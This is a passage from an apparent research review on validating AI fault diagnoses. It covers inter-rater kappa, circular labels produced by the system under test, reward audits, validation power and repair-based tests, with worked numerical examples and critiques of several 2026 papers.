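Two pairs of raters had the same kappa, 0.588, and both agreed on 71% of cases, but one pair was diagnosing students and the other was diagnosing language models. The margin of error for kappa is about 0.13 in the smaller sample and 0.07 in the larger one.

### What a reported kappa should state

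Readers need to know who the raters were, because agreement between two experts who work separately is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same model. Readers also need to know whether the raters saw the correct answer, the system's own diagnosis or each other's labels, and whether they all had the same instructions.

A paper that reports kappa should define its rating categories, because merging them can raise kappa without any change in the raters' judgements. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), two reviewers rated 120 outputs. Their kappa was 0.613 with five categories and 0.764 with two (acceptable or not).

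A single kappa can also hide a category that raters find difficult. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 for three experts who labelled 50 runs by research agents. It warns that labels about an agent's reasoning are less reliable than labels tied to files or other outputs, but doesn't give a separate kappa for each kind.

The frequency of each label matters for the same reason as in the skewed set of parser failures. A full table of the labels that each rater gave to the same cases would let readers calculate kappa, PABAK, AC1 and the agreement on each category. Researchers should also explain how they chose the cases. Beesetty, Xia, and Cohn and colleagues all used automatic labels to help select their samples, partly to include enough of each category. This is sensible for testing the categories, but kappas from these samples may not apply to failures as they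 normally occur.

Agreement also depends on which languages are covered. When reviewers of only six languages had finished, Beesetty found a kappa of 0.280, and the reviewers and the inspector reported Collapse about equally often. With all 11 languages, the kappa fell to 0.093 and the inspector reported Collapse almost twice as often as the reviewers did. The first six happened to be the languages in which the models performed best.

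Finally, a report of kappa should include the sample size and a confidence interval. In *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), two clinical reviewers agreed on 22 of 24 cases, with a kappa of 0.875. One more disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.81, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 1.

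## Labels produced by the system under test

Suppose a reward model gives the integrator the lowest score of the four modules in the pens pipeline, because the mistake becomes obvious at "96 pens remain". A researcher might check this diagnosis by using the same reward model, or a similar one, to label the faulty module. The label will probably be the integrator again, so the diagnosis will count as correct even though the parser made the error.

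### How shared errors inflate accuracy

Take 100 failures, with faults spread equally over the four modules, and compare each diagnosis with its label. The counts are invented.

| Diagnosis and label | Failures |
|---|---|
| Both right | 60 |
| Both wrong, blaming the same module | 30 |
| Both wrong, blaming different modules | 10 |

The diagnosis and the label agree in 90 failures, so the measured accuracy is 90%. If both blame the four modules equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and

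kappa = (0.90 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.87.

But the diagnosis is right in only 60 failures, so its true accuracy is 60%. Readers could not discover this from a paper that reported only the 90% and the 0.87.

In general,

measured accuracy = true accuracy + share where both blame the same wrong module − share where the diagnosis is right and the label is wrong.

In the table, this is 60% + 30% − 0%. Because of the last term, bad labels can also make a diagnosis look worse than it is. Suppose the diagnosis and the labels are still each right 60% of the time, but their mistakes are unrelated and fall evenly on the three wrong modules. Both are right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of failures, and both blame the same wrong module in 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 5%. The measured accuracy is then only 41%.

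Shared errors can therefore reverse a ranking. A second method that is right in 75% of failures, but whose mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels, would score 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 / 3 = 48%. The better method would then score 42 points below the worse one.

### When a model labels the faults

If one reward model supplies both the diagnosis and the label from the same scores, the two always agree, however bad the scores are. If the label comes from a second run with some randomness, agreement shows only that the reward model's scores are consistent between runs. DeCoRL's kappa of 0.91 could reflect this kind of agreement.

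Repeated runs of one model tend to fail on the same questions. In *ReDiS*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer four-option questions about satellite and aerial images, and sampled eight answers to each question. In the first 50 training steps, 25.5% of the answers were right. All eight answers were wrong for 24.75% of questions, compared with the roughly 9% expected if the mistakes had been unrelated. Some questions are harder than others, and eight wrong answers may differ from one another. Even so, eight runs of one model provide much less evidence than eight independent raters would.

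A related model, such as one trained on the first model's outputs, may have learned the same mistakes and may also favour explanations that resemble its own. AgenTracer has a similar problem, because DeepSeek-R1 helped label both the failures it was trained on and the failures in its own test set.

Models from different companies can share weaknesses too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven models from seven companies as judges of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They made small edits that either widened a claim (from "this basin" to "all basins") or strengthened it (by removing a word such as "may"), then checked whether the verdict changed. They set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of edits that didn't change the meaning. At these thresholds, the judges detected only 31.9% of the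 edits that changed the meaning. All seven detected widening more often than strengthening, although for one the gap was just 0.3 points.

Chen and colleagues don't report how often two judges missed the same edit, but their figures imply a minimum for some pairs. Meta's Llama 4 Scout missed 90.7% of the meaningful edits and Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash missed 83.2%, so at least 74% must have been missed by both. The overlap could be much smaller for better judges. The best of the seven, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, noticed 56.1% of the edits. All the judges were small or inexpensive models, and none was locating a faulty module, so the 74% is weak evidence of how often today's strongest models would share a wrong diagnosis.

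A labeller from another model family is still worth using, because frequent disagreement would reveal a problem that the original system's own labels could not. Agreement is weaker evidence that there is no problem, as in the tutoring study by Cohn and colleagues.

### When people review a label they have seen

Asking people to check a system's labels helps only if they reject the wrong ones. Suppose the system is right in 60 of 100 failures, and reviewers who see its labels accept all the right ones and half of the wrong ones. The final labels match the system in 60 + 20 = 80 failures, so its measured accuracy is 80%. In general,

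measured accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h,

where a is the true accuracy and h is the share of wrong labels that the reviewers accept. If they accept everything, the measured accuracy is 100% and the review has achieved nothing. A team can estimate h by mixing some deliberately wrong labels into the set and counting how many the reviewers accept.

The experts who labeled *AgentProcessBench* could see labels from three models, which may have slightly influenced their own. Settling disagreements after labeling also raises agreement, whether or not the final labels are correct. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) reports that kappa between a model's permission labels and human review rose from 0.917 to 0.967 after disagreements were settled.

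Blind labels avoid this influence. The reviewers see the failed run and the right answer, but not the rewards, the diagnosis or one another's labels. Even a small sample can expose a large error. If reviewers label 50 randomly chosen failures and the diagnosis matches 30 of their labels, its estimated accuracy is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 74%. If the reviewers are right, a true accuracy of 90% is very unlikely.

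Blind labels remove the system's influence on the reviewers, but they may still be wrong, because people and the system can make the same mistake for the same reason. For example, both may blame the module where the error appears when another module caused it.

### ARCHER's reward audit

Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, propose to compare a system's rewards directly with human diagnoses. ARCHER trains small language models to solve mathematics problems with a calculator. Each solution is a sequence of marked actions, such as planning, calling the calculator and giving the answer. Its reward is

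R = 2 × outcome + tool use + 0.5 × process + 0.25 × alignment − length penalty.

The outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The next three rewards range from 0 to 1 and measure how the model used the calculator, whether the solution followed the required structure, and how closely it resembled a reference solution. (The alignment reward counts only if the answer is right or the tool-use reward is high enough.)

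In the audit, a person reads a solution and labels the earliest dominant cause of failure, such as a wrong calculator input or a missing calculator call. The auditors then check whether the reward with the largest penalty corresponds to that label. Dixit and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed, so the audit provides no evidence that the rewards locate errors.

The formula also makes it unclear what a high agreement rate would mean. Any wrong answer loses 2 points from the outcome reward, whereas tool use can lose at most 1, process 0.5 and alignment 0.25, so the outcome reward always has the largest penalty when the answer is wrong. Dixit and colleagues refer to the largest "meaningful" penalty but don't define the term. They count the outcome reward as an expected match for four kinds of error, from faulty reasoning to stopping too early, so a method that always blamed the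 outcome could agree with all four without distinguishing them.

The tool-use reward can also miss the error it is meant to catch. Suppose a model solving the pens question enters 12 × 8 + 30 into the calculator instead of 12 × 8 − 30. A person would label this a wrong calculator input, which under the audit should lower the tool-use reward. But that reward checks only whether the model called the calculator, whether the solution contains a result, and whether the result matches the expression. The calculator correctly returns 126, so the reward stays at 1.

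Dixit and colleagues use cases where human judgments differ from the rewards to revise the weights, thresholds and process penalties. This is a sensible way to improve a reward, but the same cases can't then test it. If human judgments match the rewards on 70 of 100 cases, and the designers adjust the weights until they match on 90, the match rate on new cases might still be close to 70%. The audited cases also come from the GSM8K test set, which the paper uses for some of its main accuracy figures. Revisions based on those cases could make the GSM8K results slightly too favourable, but would not affect the results on other benchmarks in the same way.

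Another of their figures involves a more direct circularity. Dixit and colleagues report how well each reward separates right answers from wrong ones, using a measure (AUC) for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The combined reward scores 0.84, compared with 0.78 for tool use. But the combined reward includes the outcome, which it is meant to predict. A right answer earns at least 2 points before the length penalty, and a wrong answer earns at most 1.75, so the combined reward should score close to 1. Dixit and colleagues may have left the outcome out of this calculation, in which case the 0.84 is informative. If they included it, 0.84 is too low to be consistent with the reward formula.

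### Validation power

Labels can depend on the process that produced the test cases even if no reward model is involved. For example, a program may plant an error in the parser and record "parser" as the label without anyone reading the failure. Chen and colleagues call such labels provenance-inherited. Even when these labels are correct, they can make a poor test, because a method may learn to recognise signs of how the case was made.

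To measure this risk, Chen and colleagues define

validation power = people's agreement with the labels − a surface predictor's agreement with the labels.

A surface predictor uses features such as length, punctuation and formatting, but not the content that the labels are supposed to describe. If it agrees with the labels as often as people do, validation power is zero, so a high score on those labels is no evidence that a method captures the content.

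Chen and colleagues trained surface predictors on public datasets that record which of two responses is better. The table shows the predictors' chance-corrected agreement with the labels and the share of pairs in which they chose the better response. Random guessing would be right in 50% of pairs. In the last dataset, the labels depend entirely on how a program produced each response.

| Dataset | Agreement, one response at a time | Agreement, pairs | Pairs right |
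|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
| Labels from the generation process | 0.993 | 0.993 | 99.6% |

A judge could get nearly every pair right in the last dataset without understanding any of the responses. The public datasets are much better, but in all of them surface features give some indication of the correct choice. RM-Bench has the least of this problem because it varies the style of both good and bad responses. RewardBench limits the length of the better response to stop judges from favouring long answers, but as a result, choosing the shorter response is right in 59.7% of pairs.

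MT-Bench fits the theory poorly. Its labels are human votes, yet the surface predictor does better on it than on any other public dataset in the table. Chen and colleagues accept that either their definition is incomplete or people's preferences depend substantially on length. Human labels therefore do not guarantee high validation power.

They also argue that testing one response at a time makes these datasets look safer than testing pairs does. This is less clear than they suggest, because they compare chance-corrected agreement for single responses with uncorrected accuracy for pairs. When both are corrected for chance, the predictor does worse on pairs than on single responses for RewardBench and RM-Bench. The table also omits people's agreement with the labels, so it gives only one of the two terms in validation power.

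RecordRoute found 86.75% of the planted faults in *Who&When Pro* with the content words hidden. Even people who found every fault would score only about 13 points higher, so there is little room for a better score to show understanding.

The 100 failures at the start of this section are a more extreme case. An expert who diagnosed every failure correctly would match 60 of the labels, while the reward-based diagnosis matches 90. If we treat that diagnosis as the surface predictor, validation power is 60 − 90 = −30 points. We should be suspicious of a method that matches the labels more often than careful experts do.

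Planted changes also need checking because some don't do what their designers intended. Three annotators judged Chen and colleagues' edits without knowing which sentence had been edited. The majority confirmed the intended change in 246 of 288 meaningful edits, or 85%. Some edits that were supposed to be harmless also changed the meaning. A language model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. In the first batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences, the annotators judged that 67.4% had changed in meaning. After a program screened out such phrases, the figure fell to 10.9%.

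Blind checks like these show whether a planted change is real, but not whether natural errors resemble it. Chen and colleagues also designed a comparison between inherited labels and new blind labels to measure how much the inherited ones inflate a judge's accuracy, but have not yet run it.

### Outside answers as labels

As a different safeguard, ReDiS ties the diagnosis to reference answers from outside the system. One part of the model, the Reasoner, proposes eight answers to a question about an image and states the visual evidence for each. Another part, the Diagnoser, judges whether the image supports each answer and its evidence, and labels the pair supported, partly hallucinated (a sound answer with some unreliable evidence), hallucinated or unverifiable. Neither part has access to the reference answer until it has finished.

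The Reasoner's reward for each candidate is

correct × (2 + 0.1 × format + 0.25 × credibility),

where "correct" is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, "format" scores the layout, and "credibility" comes from the Diagnoser's verdicts. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing, however strongly the Diagnoser supports it. The two parts can't raise the Reasoner's reward by agreeing on the same wrong answer.

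The Diagnoser's targets also come from the reference answers. A right answer should receive the verdict "supported", and a wrong one "hallucinated". These targets check the Diagnoser's judgement of the answer but not of the evidence. Suppose the Reasoner correctly says that a roof is red, but some of its evidence describes the wrong building. The most accurate verdict is "partly hallucinated", but it earns half credit while "supported" earns full credit, so training favours the verdict that overlooks the false evidence.

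Such cases may be common early in training. In the first 50 steps, 25.5% of answers were right, which is about what guessing among four options would achieve, so many of the answers with the target "supported" may have been right by luck. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these targets are only proxies and that a right answer doesn't prove the intermediate claims.

Training raised the average accuracy of the smallest version of ReDiS from 49.83% to 55.75%. Without the Diagnoser, it reached 54.57%, so the Diagnoser seems to account for about 1.2 of the 5.9 points gained. This shows that the Diagnoser's feedback was useful in training, but Liu and colleagues don't score its verdicts directly, so it's unclear how often it identified the faulty evidence.

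### Shuffled rewards

Another check is to shuffle the rewards among failures and run the diagnosis again. If accuracy hardly changes, the diagnosis must depend on something else, such as which module usually fails. The check is especially useful when a language model is given both the log and the rewards, since its diagnosis might not depend on the rewards.

For a fixed rule that uses a failure's rewards to blame one module, shuffling adds little information beyond kappa. Moving whole sets of rewards between failures doesn't change how often the rule blames each module, so the expected accuracy after shuffling equals the chance agreement in kappa's formula. For the method in the first section of this report, which was 68% accurate, both would be about 34%.

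Shuffling also can't detect circular labels. In the example of 100 failures, shuffling the rewards used for the diagnosis while leaving the labels alone would cut the measured accuracy from 90% to about 25%. Much of that drop would come from breaking the match between the diagnosis and labels that repeat its mistakes, so it would overstate how much information the rewards contain about faults.

### Repairing the blamed component

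A repair test does not use fault labels. Engineers fix the component the system identified as faulty, rerun the task and count how often the failure disappears. For comparison, they then put equal effort into fixing a different component and repeat the count, because almost any change might sometimes help.

Suppose that repairing the faulty module fixes 90% of failures and repairing any other module fixes 15%, through luck or because it compensates for the fault. With four equally common faults, and another module chosen at random for the comparison, the results would be:

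| True accuracy of the diagnosis | Fixed by repairing the blamed module | Fixed by repairing another module |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 34% | 34% |
| 60% | 60% | 25% |
| 90% | 83% | 18% |

The test clearly distinguishes a diagnostic method with 60% accuracy from one with 90% accuracy, although circular labels could give both a score of 90%. An outside check must establish whether the final answer is right. With the original reward model as the check, a repair may count as successful only because that model overrates the new answer.

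Several recent systems use blame to guide repairs, but their results are harder to interpret because they don't make this comparison. *ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that improves its own harness, the software that runs its tools and manages its context. The agent compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, looks for recurring weaknesses and edits the relevant code. It works on five modules separately, including tool use, context management and detecting when a task is complete, then combines the results.

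The agent's review of its own edits would be weak evidence by itself, but Wu and colleagues used each task's own evaluator to decide whether an attempt succeeded, and they took the training tasks from different sources than the final tests. After training on related tasks, the success rate rose from 47.57% to 52.43% on TerminalBench 2.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, and from 73.40% to 76.40% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repair. Training on terminal tasks also raised the software result to 75.80%, and training on software tasks raised the terminal result to 49.44%.

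The gain from 47.57% to 52.43% on the 89 terminal tasks is 13 extra successes in 267 attempts (three per task), so chance could explain a good part of it. The software gain rests on 1,500 attempts and is more convincing. These outside tests show that the edits probably helped overall, but they provide little evidence about localisation, because ModularRSI works on every module separately and can improve without identifying which one caused a particular failure. Wu and colleagues report that performance falls if the agent can't compare successful and failed attempts. That supports the use of the comparison, but doesn't show that the agent identified the right module.

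*AutoMem* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to choosing between modules. It divides an agent's long-term memory into four modules, which determine what to record, how to store it, how to retrieve it and how to maintain it. AutoMem discards failures unrelated to memory, such as timeouts, then assigns each remaining failure to one module. Written feedback about that module guides the next design. Across six combinations of benchmark and language model, the resulting designs beat the strongest human-designed memory systems by 2.8 points on average.

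This gain doesn't show that the blame was accurate either. In a preliminary experiment, Du and colleagues chose combinations of modules at random. The best one scored 69.7% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, compared with 67.8% for the best fixed design. Trying many combinations can therefore improve the score without any diagnosis of failures. AutoMem also beats larger random searches, but it learns from the scores of earlier designs as well as from the blame, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

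Du and colleagues also found that the modules' effects are "coupled rather than additive", so a correct diagnosis can fail the repair test. Repairing one module alone may change nothing, as in the earlier case of two faulty retrievers. Engineers could test whether it matters which module AutoMem blames by sending the same amount of feedback to a randomly chosen module and seeing whether the designs improve just as much.
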